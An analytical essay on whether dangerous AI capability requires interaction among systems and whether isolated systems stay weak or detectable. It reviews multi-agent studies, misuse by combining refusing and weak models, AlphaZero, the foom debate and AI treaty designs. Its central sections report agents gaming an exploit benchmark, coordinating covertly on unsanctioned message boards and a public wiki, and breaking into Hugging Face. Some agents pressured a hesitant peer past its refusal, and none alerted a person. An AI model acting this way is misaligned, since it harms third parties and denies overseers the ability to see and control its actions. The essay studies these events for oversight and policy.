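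Kim and colleagues tested 13 groups that mixed stronger and weaker models on web searches. Those with a coordinator averaged 12.6 points below similar teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated did two points better, mostly because of their stronger members. In one exception, among Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers completed 42% of the tasks, compared with 32% when every member was strong.

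These groups combined strong and weak models, or models from different companies, rather than specialists in different fields. The experiments leave the most important part of the patchwork hypothesis largely untested.

These experiments also used small groups, and Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents. An older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five when it worked under a coordinator. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that a group of ten would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent about seven.

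*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit in web development. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight. In larger groups, coordination used more tokens than the agents saved by sharing the work. This finding about token use doesn't show that larger groups produced worse software.

Neither result rules out gains in networks of thousands. Coordination also takes a lot of effort in human institutions, which have developed ways to keep most people from having to talk to most others. Evans and colleagues draw on history that took place among populations over centuries, whereas these groups of agents worked on one task and then stopped. Kim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether much larger groups would develop useful specialisation or be overwhelmed by their own messages.

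### Harm from combinations of safe models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) came closer to measuring a dangerous capability than the controlled comparisons above, none of which set out to measure one. They asked whether models that seem safe one at a time could enable harm together. The strongest models they tested had the skill for harmful tasks but refused, while the weaker models often agreed but lacked the skill. A person could use one of each to get results that neither model would produce alone.

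Combining models made the largest difference when the aim was to produce software with deliberate security flaws. One combination succeeded 43% of the time, while each of its two models alone managed about 3% or less. Other combinations gained less. One weak model succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with a stronger partner. When Jones and colleagues divided the work into parts but gave every part to the same model, these gains did not appear. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so the exact rates are less certain than if experts had judged them.

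Later work suggests that the size of the effect depends on the field. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found a modest increase in misuse on questions about cyberattacks and a larger one on questions about biology.

These results are good evidence that testing models one at a time can miss a danger, but weaker evidence that dangerous capability comes from interaction. The strong model already had most of the skill, and its refusals made it safe. A rule-breaker with a strong model that never refuses would not need a second model. The person using the models also passed material between them, so the models never had to communicate.

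Other research concerns harmful behaviour in groups more than new abilities. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which agents in a simulated market learned to divide it among themselves and keep prices high without being told to collude. In other experiments, groups developed biases that their members did not show alone. These dangers arise from interaction, but the agents did not become able to do anything a single agent could not.

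Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, say that research on large-scale harm from interacting AI is only just beginning. They work through imagined cases, such as trading agents that destabilise an electricity grid, and do not test real systems.

The most useful test of whether dangerous capability requires interaction would give a group of agents and a single agent the same dangerous task, computing budget and method of checking the result, using agents that don't refuse the task. It would be strong evidence that interaction is required if the group succeeded and the single agent kept failing as its computing budget grew. In experiments so far, groups have done better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. One person or team controlled all the agents in each experiment, so a developer could get any gains found without interacting with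 anyone else's systems.

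## Agent networks that formed unplanned in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI started working together, although OpenAI had set them up to work alone. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Kim and colleagues had tested no group larger than nine.

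The incident is relevant to step 1 of the argument because the agents may have achieved together what none could have achieved alone. It is also relevant to step 3 because they left signs for more than two months before OpenAI understood what was happening.

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers found in six days at OpenAI, relying heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details, and their work mainly covered 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have therefore examined how the agents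 cooperated, but the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed comes from OpenAI itself.

### From separate tests to a group

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and a computing budget. Some could run for several days.

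Many of the ExploitGym tasks have no solution. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs in the test can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents mostly turned to each other when they were stuck. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A task from that set was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

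On 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks found that other agents were using the same internal server and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents on this message board were trying to get passing marks for tasks they could not do. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had reached each answer, so they looked for clues about the grader, including at Hugging Face. On 11 July one agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The agents ran their own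 commands on dozens of servers and copied some private data and code. They went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check on how agents reached their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. The break-in was serious but well short of the large-scale harm that defines a dangerous capability.

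### What the group added

Some agents looked for weaknesses, some searched for login details, and some organised the other agents. One agent reasoned that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself, and became a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from the coordinator, sometimes through another agent that had passed on part of its own job.

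They also developed rules, such as naming one owner for each shared resource and letting any agent call for a pause or a veto. The rules worked unevenly. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and one announced a risky step but left only about 40 seconds for objections.

Agents could also hand their work to a successor. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings, and the new agent noted that it could skip one question because the first had already looked into it. Agents could also build on the work of agents they had never met. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and continued from there, a week after many of those earlier agents had stopped.

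OpenAI says that by pooling their work and computing, the agents amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". This doesn't prove that interaction itself added anything, because pooling can have the same effect just by providing more computing. Suppose a discovery takes 40 hours of work and each agent's budget covers ten. No agent can make the discovery alone, but four agents that pass on their notes can, and so can one agent with a budget of 40 hours.

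Wijk and colleagues make the stronger claim that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their main reason is that some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. An agent that crashes its own run can't learn from the crash, and an agent that submits its answer stops before it can see what happens next. Other agents on the board could watch and record the result. Agents with little budget left sometimes volunteered for such experiments, and others pressed them to go through with it.

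Letting one agent run longer would not replace these experiments, so they are better evidence for interaction than pooling is. But the experiments needed several copies and a record of what happened to each. A developer could provide both by running the copies separately on its own machines, logging the results, and giving the log to the next copy.

Wijk and colleagues caution that it is hard to know without further experiments how difficult the milestones were, and hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents still had not found the general method they were looking for to pass impossible tasks.

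Neither account describes a comparison group of the same agents without a message board. The tens of thousands of agents that never joined can't serve as one, because they already differed from those that did. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join if they had harder tasks or could do more reasoning.

The agents were also a poor example of the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe. About 95% of them ran the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that OpenAI also sells. The agents had different tasks, notes and remaining budgets, but their underlying skills hardly differed.

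That shared model was already very capable on its own, and the hardest steps did not need hundreds of agents. OpenAI's technical report describes two agents that separately gained full control of the machines running their tests, and the second then found its own way onto the internet. A single agent found working Hugging Face login details on 10 July and the first way into Hugging Face's systems the next day. It did not work entirely alone, because it had taken up the search for login details after another agent raised the idea on the board.

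Interaction also affected what agents were willing to do. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, though the investigators found none that alerted a person. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, part of the danger came from getting around a refusal.

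Each agent's setup also mattered. OpenAI later found that giving agents taking ExploitGym the same instructions and surrounding software as its customers' agents could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The incident is therefore good evidence that interaction can amplify a danger. It is weak evidence that danger arises only from interaction, because the group consisted of copies of one strong model with very large budgets and reduced safeguards.

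### Sixty-eight days of signs

The first note between agents dates from 12 May, during the training of new research models. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July, 68 days later. In between, several people saw part of that activity.

| Date | What there was to notice | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | More agents find the note and start leaving their own |
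| Late May | Messages from an agent, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | A team inside OpenAI | Training and testing continue |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity | A monitoring tool, then security staff | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and a message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server that the agents use for messages fails under their traffic | Monitoring systems, then security staff | OpenAI rebuilds the server, which also wipes the board, and resumes testing on 7 July |
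| 8 July | Agents start a new board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | The group grows to about 1,200 agents |
| 13–16 July | An intruder in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | It cuts off access on 13 July and discloses the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | A monitoring tool, then security staff | OpenAI starts stopping the tests and finds the link to Hugging Face the next day |

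On 27 June, security staff saw the message board, understood that agents were using it, and let the test continue. OpenAI says that a week later, the leaders responsible for handling the outage did not know about the board or what the messages between agents meant, even though they were deciding whether to restart the tests.

Each sign also had an ordinary explanation. OpenAI trains its models to exchange messages on some tasks, so a message between agents may not have looked alarming. The July outage looked like a break-in at one server, so staff gave it the usual response, closing the weak points and cancelling the stolen access. This removed the old board, but the agents still had reasons to make one, and they had a new one about a day after testing resumed.

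OpenAI uses AI monitors to read the reasoning that its models write down as they work. These monitors might have connected the signs, but OpenAI was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI checked this after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was critical. In an interview with Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, he called reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

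Logs of this kind help only someone with access to the developer's systems. Most of the cooperation took place on a server inside OpenAI, where an outside monitor could not have seen it. Outsiders could observe only the agents' dealings with other companies, and in July those were already part of the attack or the preparation for it. Hugging Face might have found earlier traces, because agents in separate training runs had used other people's exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, but it would still have had to work out that an AI developer's agents were behind them.

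The two companies identified the attackers only by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel login details that Hugging Face had already cancelled. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Hugging Face knew of an attack by an unknown intruder, while OpenAI knew of agents that had misbehaved on its own network, so either company could have interpreted its own evidence correctly and still missed the connection.

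### A second network on a public wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers published collusion.wiki, an analysis of about 18,000 posts that AI agents had made on an old German-language wiki under more than 3,700 names. The researchers worked from the wiki's public edit history, which let them reconstruct pages that its moderators had deleted. They think this network was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

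The agents were doing timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. OpenAI apparently meant them to read the web but not write to it. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that had finished could tell the next one the questions. The benefit came almost entirely from access to information. An agent that knew the questions in advance was no more skilled, but it had more time to look up the answers.

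The first successful post appeared on 24 May, and activity jumped on 16 June. Over the next seven days, the agents made around 13,000 edits on a wiki that had otherwise received 20 edits in the past decade. A simple count of edits would have revealed the unusual activity.

The researchers also had good evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. Many had chosen names that mentioned OpenAI, and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received visits from internet addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's web-reading tool. From 21 June, visitors with addresses registered to OpenAI itself browsed the wiki as a person would. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July.

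collusion.wiki infers that OpenAI's staff had found the network and shut it down. If so, people at OpenAI knew almost two weeks before the July outage that some of its agents were cooperating through a channel nobody had approved. The two reports of 26 August do not explicitly mention the wiki. However, OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face attack had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

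The wiki is the better of the two cases for step 3, because people with no access to OpenAI's systems found a hidden group of agents and probably identified its owner. This was possible because the site kept a public history and the agents did little to hide where they came from. A developer running a forbidden system would have good reason to avoid sites with a public history and to hide its agents' origin. The analysis also appeared more than two months after the last posts. The researchers could read what the agents wrote to one another, but they could not tell which model the agents ran or whether the agents were being trained or tested. A regulator would need that kind of information to decide whether a system was illegal.

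## Whether an isolated system stays weak

Outsiders noticed OpenAI's agents because the agents broke into another company's servers and wrote on a public wiki. A developer that kept its agents inside its own building would leave no such signs. According to step 2 of the argument, its system would also be weak, but whether that is true depends on what the system is cut off from.

### Four kinds of isolation

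"Isolated" can mean at least four things:

1. Cut off from live contact. Once trained, the system exchanges nothing with anyone outside the project.
2. Cut off from other developers' systems. It does not use them, and nobody built it from their weights or trained it on their output.
3. Cut off from other instances. It runs alone, without even a copy of itself to exchange messages with.
4. Cut off from human knowledge. It has learned nothing from what people have written or done.

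A system can be isolated in one of these senses and well connected in another. For example, a firm could train a model from scratch on public text, move it to a private data centre with no outside connection, and run a million copies that send one another messages. Someone could also download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy and run privately, and run a single instance on a computer with no internet access. AlphaZero, a real example, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The table shows what each system could draw on.

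| Case | Live contact with outsiders | Other developers' systems | Other instances | Human knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies in a private data centre | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero during training | No | No | Yes, it played itself | Little beyond the rules |
| One downloaded model, offline | No | Yes, another developer trained it | No | Yes |

None of the three has live contact with outsiders. A rule-breaker would want this kind of isolation, because a monitor on the network could see live contact. Cutting a system off from other instances or from human knowledge might weaken it far more, but a rule-breaker has no reason to do either, because extra copies need only computing power and a library of text fits on a few disks.

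Much of the appeal of the argument for step 2 comes from confusing these senses. Heylighen's closed box is convincing if the mind inside has never interacted with the world. But a model trained on human writing has already had a great deal of that interaction second-hand before the box is closed.

### What AlphaZero learned alone

AlphaZero is the clearest test of how far a system can get without other people's systems or examples. Its developer, DeepMind, gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no record of how people play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it went from random moves to superhuman play in all three games within 24 hours.

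The method works as follows. A neural network looks at a position and produces two guesses: how good each possible move is, and who will win. A search program uses these guesses to look ahead, which usually turns up better moves than the network's first guess, and plays both sides of a game with them. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖w‖²

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, p is its first guess about the moves, and π is the search's choice of moves. The last term, with a small constant c, keeps the weights w from growing too large. The network learns to predict results better and to guess immediately what it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from these better guesses, so at each stage the network trains on choices slightly better than those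 it can make without searching.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program that experts had refined for years, after four hours of training. It later played Stockfish 100 times without losing, even though it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero frequently played all 12 of the most common human openings during training. It had discovered them by itself, whereas human players needed generations of games and books to build up that knowledge.

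Go also supports this point. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the game as so subtle that no scientist could write down successful rules of thumb for it. Programs had to learn them, at first from databases of human games and later from self-play. Human knowledge helped at first, but later programs could do without it.

Self-play produced superhuman ability without sending any sign beyond DeepMind's own computers, so the argument fails even if self-play counts as interaction. Some readers will say it does, and Evans and colleagues might agree, since they count a debate inside one model's reasoning as social. If it doesn't, the ability arose without interaction.

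However, AlphaZero's success has a narrow basis. The rules of chess are complete and short, a computer can play millions of games, and the result is always clear. A system can therefore learn chess without any information from outside. This is partly true of hacking, since a builder can install a copy of the software it hopes to attack and test attempts on it, although it may not know how the real target has set that software up. It is much less true of biology, where nobody has a complete simulator and experiments need materials, physical work and time.

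AlphaZero also depended on the outside world before training began. People had invented its learning method, and it used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games. A rule-breaker would also have to obtain chips, which may help inspectors who track hardware, but that has nothing to do with interaction between AI systems.

### A society inside one building

Ngo (2020) argues in *AGIs as collectives* that the first AGI would probably not remain a single system for long. Even a developer that trained only one would have strong incentives to copy it many times to get more work done. If the work involved discovering things, the developer would also benefit from letting the copies share what they found. Ngo calls the resulting group a collective AGI.

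This kind of collective differs from the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe because each member is generally intelligent and so can take on any role. The members may also start out identical. Ngo compares the collective to humanity from the point of view of chimpanzees, who were threatened by the shared culture of millions of people rather than by any one clever person.

This supports the idea behind step 1, that groups become powerful in ways individuals don't. It also undermines step 2, because a developer with enough chips can run such a group without interacting with other people's systems. OpenAI's agents in July were mostly copies of one model, and they developed their division of labour on one company's server.

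How much a society of copies adds is less certain. A comment on the LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that running 1.2 million identical instances of a model wastes much of the hardware's potential, compared with letting them specialise. If so, a closed society of exact copies would be weaker than an open one of the same size. But whoever holds the weights can train some of the copies further on chemistry and others on programming, which takes more computing but no more contact with outside systems.

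*AGIs as collectives* gives another reason for doubt. Ngo thinks that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one brain have developed to fit each other. A group has a compensating advantage, since people can improve how they work together much more easily than they can improve their brains. A rule-breaker could fit either one large model or many copies in the same building, so the choice depends only on which works better.

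The number of systems in such a building depends on how copies are counted. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counted these as about ten minds rather than millions, because all the copies of a model would share the same values.

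*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, counts AIs in a similar way. It treats instances that work towards the same end as parts of one AI, and uses "a single AI" only for machinery that does not seriously compete with itself. It also concedes that how to count AIs is probably more a question of words than substance, because AIs lack the clear boundaries between individuals that evolution gave to animals.

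Donald Hobson, in a comment on Ngo's post, suggested a test that gives a different answer. If every cable between two sets of computers were cut and both sides kept working towards goals, they would count as two systems. By this test, a million copies of an agent would be a million systems. Hobson also listed degrees of sameness between AIs, from exact duplicates, through copies that share memories only up to some date, to systems with different designs. Most of OpenAI's agents in July were between these extremes, with the same weights but different tasks and notes.

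The four-step argument fails whether a million cooperating copies count as one system or as a million. If they are one system, then one system can have everything a society has, and step 1 is false. If they are a million systems, step 1 might be true, but all the interaction it requires could take place among systems with the same owner, and a system that avoids outsiders need not be weak. Monitoring depends on who owns the systems, because a third party has little chance of seeing a message unless it passes from one owner to another.

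Legal projects might be isolated in this way too. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of discussion notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, records his suggestion that an international AI project might deserve to be almost completely isolated from the world. There would be little reason to protect such a project so heavily if isolation made it harmless.

### Hanson's economy and Yudkowsky's basement

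The best case for step 2 comes from economics. Hanson made it at length in a dispute with Yudkowsky that began in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky, who studies how advanced AI might go wrong, thought that an AI able to improve its own design might rise from obscurity to overwhelming power in a very short time, which he and Hanson called "foom". Hanson thought that a whole economy of systems might advance rapidly together, but that one project was very unlikely to get far ahead of the rest.

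Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to reveal itself only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to believe such a plan could work.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, text with links and video conferencing. The team understood where computing was going long before almost everyone else, and used its own tools to improve those tools. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that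 Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen a modern computer in advance.

Hanson found the same pattern on a larger scale. Three past changes sharply raised the growth of human capacities: the arrival of humans, farming, and industry. In his reading, each spread its gains more evenly than the one before, and all three seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He called these three cases a weak guide. He also listed conditions that keep competitors close together. Firms that need one another's products share in one another's success, and leaks and common standards let other firms copy the leader.

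Yudkowsky answered that AIs would find it hard to trade what they know. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time might each form a concept of it, but they would store it in different ways, so neither could just copy the other's. If their designs differed, each would find it easier to learn from the raw data than from the other AI. Improvements to an AI's own program would be even harder to share. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI would do most of its own thinking and keep most of its own gains. He made an exception for AIs of the same design that someone had deliberately built to share.

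He also rejected something very close to the patchwork hypothesis. In his view, a mind is like an economy whose final products depend on many shared production lines. An AI that could do biological research as a person does, but no other human work, would be like an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He therefore didn't expect to see a collection of narrow AIs that could together do everything a human can, though none could alone.

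He also argued that speed could turn a small lead into a large one. If someone today shows a 50% improvement to a chip in a laboratory, others have time to catch up, because using the improvement requires building a factory. But suppose that simulated human minds did the research at 10,000 times human speed, and that their owners could rebuild their hardware at once. A group that got the improvement 50 minutes early could do almost a year's worth of human-speed research on the next one before others caught up. A project that contains more of its own supply chain can use more of its lead to get further ahead.

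Hanson replied that young technologies always come in many incompatible designs and then settle on a few standards, and that those who start from scratch alone rarely beat groups that share their work. He was more open to a sudden winner in one case, the simulation of human brains. He granted that if a single group found the last missing piece when computers were already cheap, it might gain enormous wealth and could even turn its lead into military power.

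AI has since developed in a way that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described very well. Hanson was right that a capable system needs a vast amount of human content. But he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right design, and today's models came from something closer to that than he expected. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about trade, at least for finished work, since agents from different companies can now exchange plain language through shared protocols. His exception, AIs of one design that share what they learn, is now ordinary, since any developer can create such a group by starting more instances of its model.

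No small project has suddenly overtaken the world either. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of foom as a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours, to a level far above anything else. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* questions Yudkowsky's apparent belief that a small organisation could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. The doubt is reasonable because training a leading model takes resources that a small group doesn't have, and the best models come from companies with thousands of staff.

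But a rule-breaker does not need to win that race, and it can keep its own work secret while using other people's progress. In one exchange, Yudkowsky described a participant that stops sharing but continues to watch what everyone else publishes, so it benefits from open research and adds private advances of its own. Hanson's comparison of isolated and connected regions works best when isolation stops knowledge from moving in or out, as an ocean or a closed border might. A closed AI project's staff can still read the latest papers. The project loses a narrower set of things, namely customers whose complaints reveal its mistakes, knowledge that firms don't publish, and services that others will provide only to someone they can identify.

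### Starting from someone else's model

A rule-breaker can also avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that these models trail the best models by about four months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

These figures change what step 2 has to claim. In the first section, the argument needed C(B, T), the best that an isolated builder can reach with a given budget and time, to stay below the danger level θ. If O is the ability of the best open-weight model, then anyone who can afford to run that model has

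C(B, T) ≥ O

from the first day, before doing any work of their own. So the condition can hold only while every open-weight model is below θ. That depends on what other developers choose to publish, and a monitor that watches traffic between agents has no influence over it.

Downloading a model is a kind of interaction, since it depends on another developer's work. But it happens only once, and thousands of people do the same for legal purposes. The computer's owner can then disconnect it for good and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The copy continues to work even if the developer later withdraws the model.

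The four-month lag is an average, and the gap might be larger on the particular skill a rule-breaker needs, as AISI's range for cyber tasks suggests. An isolated owner with plenty of chips can make up some of the difference through test-time scaling, in which a model gets better results by using more computing power on each task while it runs. This lets the owner get more from a fixed set of weights than an ordinary user would. There may be a ceiling, since Tillman (2026) notes that one kind of test-time scaling helps only up to the largest amount of computing per task that the developer used in training.

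A government might avoid any lag by stealing a model. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume China's ruling party has already got into their systems and could take what it really wanted. This is one person's account of private conversations, but if it is correct, a state could start its isolated project with a stolen copy of the world's best model, and O in the formula would then be that model's ability.

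### Weak compared with what?

Much of the disagreement about isolated systems comes from using "weak" in two senses. A system can be weak relative to other systems, or weak in absolute terms, meaning that it can't do a particular thing. Hanson's argument is about relative weakness, but a dangerous capability is absolute, because whether a system has it doesn't depend on how capable other systems are.

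An isolated system can fall far behind its rivals and still become dangerous. Suppose that connected developers double the ability of their systems every four months and an isolated builder does so every twelve. Both start at the same level, and a system becomes dangerous at three times that level. The connected developers reach it after about six months and the isolated builder after about 19. After two years, the connected systems have 64 times their original ability and the isolated one has four times, so the isolated system is sixteen times weaker than its rivals but has been dangerous for about five months.

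In this example, isolation delays dangerous capability by about 13 months. The delay could be valuable if governments use it to prepare, but it is a different kind of protection from the one described in step 2, in which the isolated system never reaches dangerous capability.

In a contest, the same figures lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker has at least half the defender's ability. The isolated builder starts level with everyone else and drops below half after six months. From then on, it is safe to ignore, and safer each month. In the formula, θ now rises with the ability of the connected systems instead of staying fixed, and it rises faster than the isolated builder's ability.

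A rule-breaker that stops building its own models and downloads each new open-weight model instead would stay roughly four months behind, rather than falling further back each year. Whether four months is enough to protect defenders depends on how they use the time.

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a contest. If defenders get better models four months before attackers do, they can look for flaws in their own software and repair them first. But that lead doesn't protect a hospital that takes a year to install a repair, and an attacker can choose the slowest target. The attackers' relative weakness helps only to the extent that the defenders' discoveries reach the people who need them. Better methods can exist for a long time before everyone uses them. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned a finding that productivity differs between factories by a factor of five, and that the less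 efficient ones take ten years to go out of business.

An isolated system that attacks a network also ends its isolation, because it has to contact its target. That gives step 3 one more chance to work, but by then the dangerous system exists, and defenders may have only hours to react, as at Hugging Face.

The capability needed to make a known biological weapon is closer to a fixed level, because whether a person can follow the steps does not depend on how good other people's models are. Better systems elsewhere can still raise θ, for instance by speeding up vaccines or improving the checks that companies make before they sell genetic material, but they do not remove the knowledge in a weaker model. The builder also does not need to connect the system to anything, since a person can read its instructions from a screen and carry them out by hand.

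There is some evidence that models have not reached that level, at least for beginners. Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in February 2026 in which novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models and others with only ordinary internet resources. Those with the models were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of tasks. This counts against the idea that any model that does well on written biology questions can make an untrained person dangerous. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text.

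The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have those skills and might need help with something else. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the models it tested were from mid-2025. With a lag of about four months, a model that anyone can download in December 2026 is roughly as capable as the best models of August 2026, which are a year newer than those in the trial.

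## What would make an AI design illegal

A dangerous system that runs offline in a private building may be legal, depending on the law. The law also determines what inspectors have to look for. If it limits the size of training runs, they will look for large collections of chips and pass over a small model that can help someone make a weapon. To enforce a law against that ability, they would have to test models regardless of size.

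### Five ways to draw the line

The most common proposal is a limit on **training compute**, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) such as single additions or multiplications. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it.

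Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that the proposals generally set lower compute limits than existing laws do.

A rule can also forbid a method. Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. It would also restrict research into making training much more efficient and into spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the British campaign group ControlAI, would make it a crime to work intentionally on AI systems that carry out AI research largely by themselves.

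Other rules would forbid an ability, however the developer achieved it. Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough different abilities becomes unacceptable. ControlAI's draft is more specific and names four skills as warning signs: breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. It would treat work designed to materially improve any of these skills as helping to develop superintelligence.

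A licensing rule forbids whatever the government has not approved. The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to get authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and further approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. An unlicensed model might have exactly the same weights as a licensed one.

Finally, a law can forbid a particular use of AI. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques, social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions. Someone can break these rules with an ordinary model that is legal for other purposes.

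The table shows what an outside observer could see of a breach, meaning someone with no access to the developer's buildings, computers or staff.

| What the rule forbids | Example | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Too much training compute | MIRI draft treaty, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Large chip purchases, buildings and power use, but not the number of operations |
| A method | MIRI draft treaty's list of approved techniques | Almost nothing, because the evidence is in the training code |
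| An ability | Sanders and Casar bill | Nothing until someone tests the system or it uses the ability |
| Lack of a licence | Sanders and Casar bill | A model missing from the register, if there is a public one and the observer can tell which model is running |
| A use | EU AI Act | Sometimes the act itself or its effects on people |

Only breaches of the licence and use rules give a network monitor much evidence before a forbidden system attacks someone. A monitor can't tell from an agent's message how many operations went into training its model.

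### The law in December 2026

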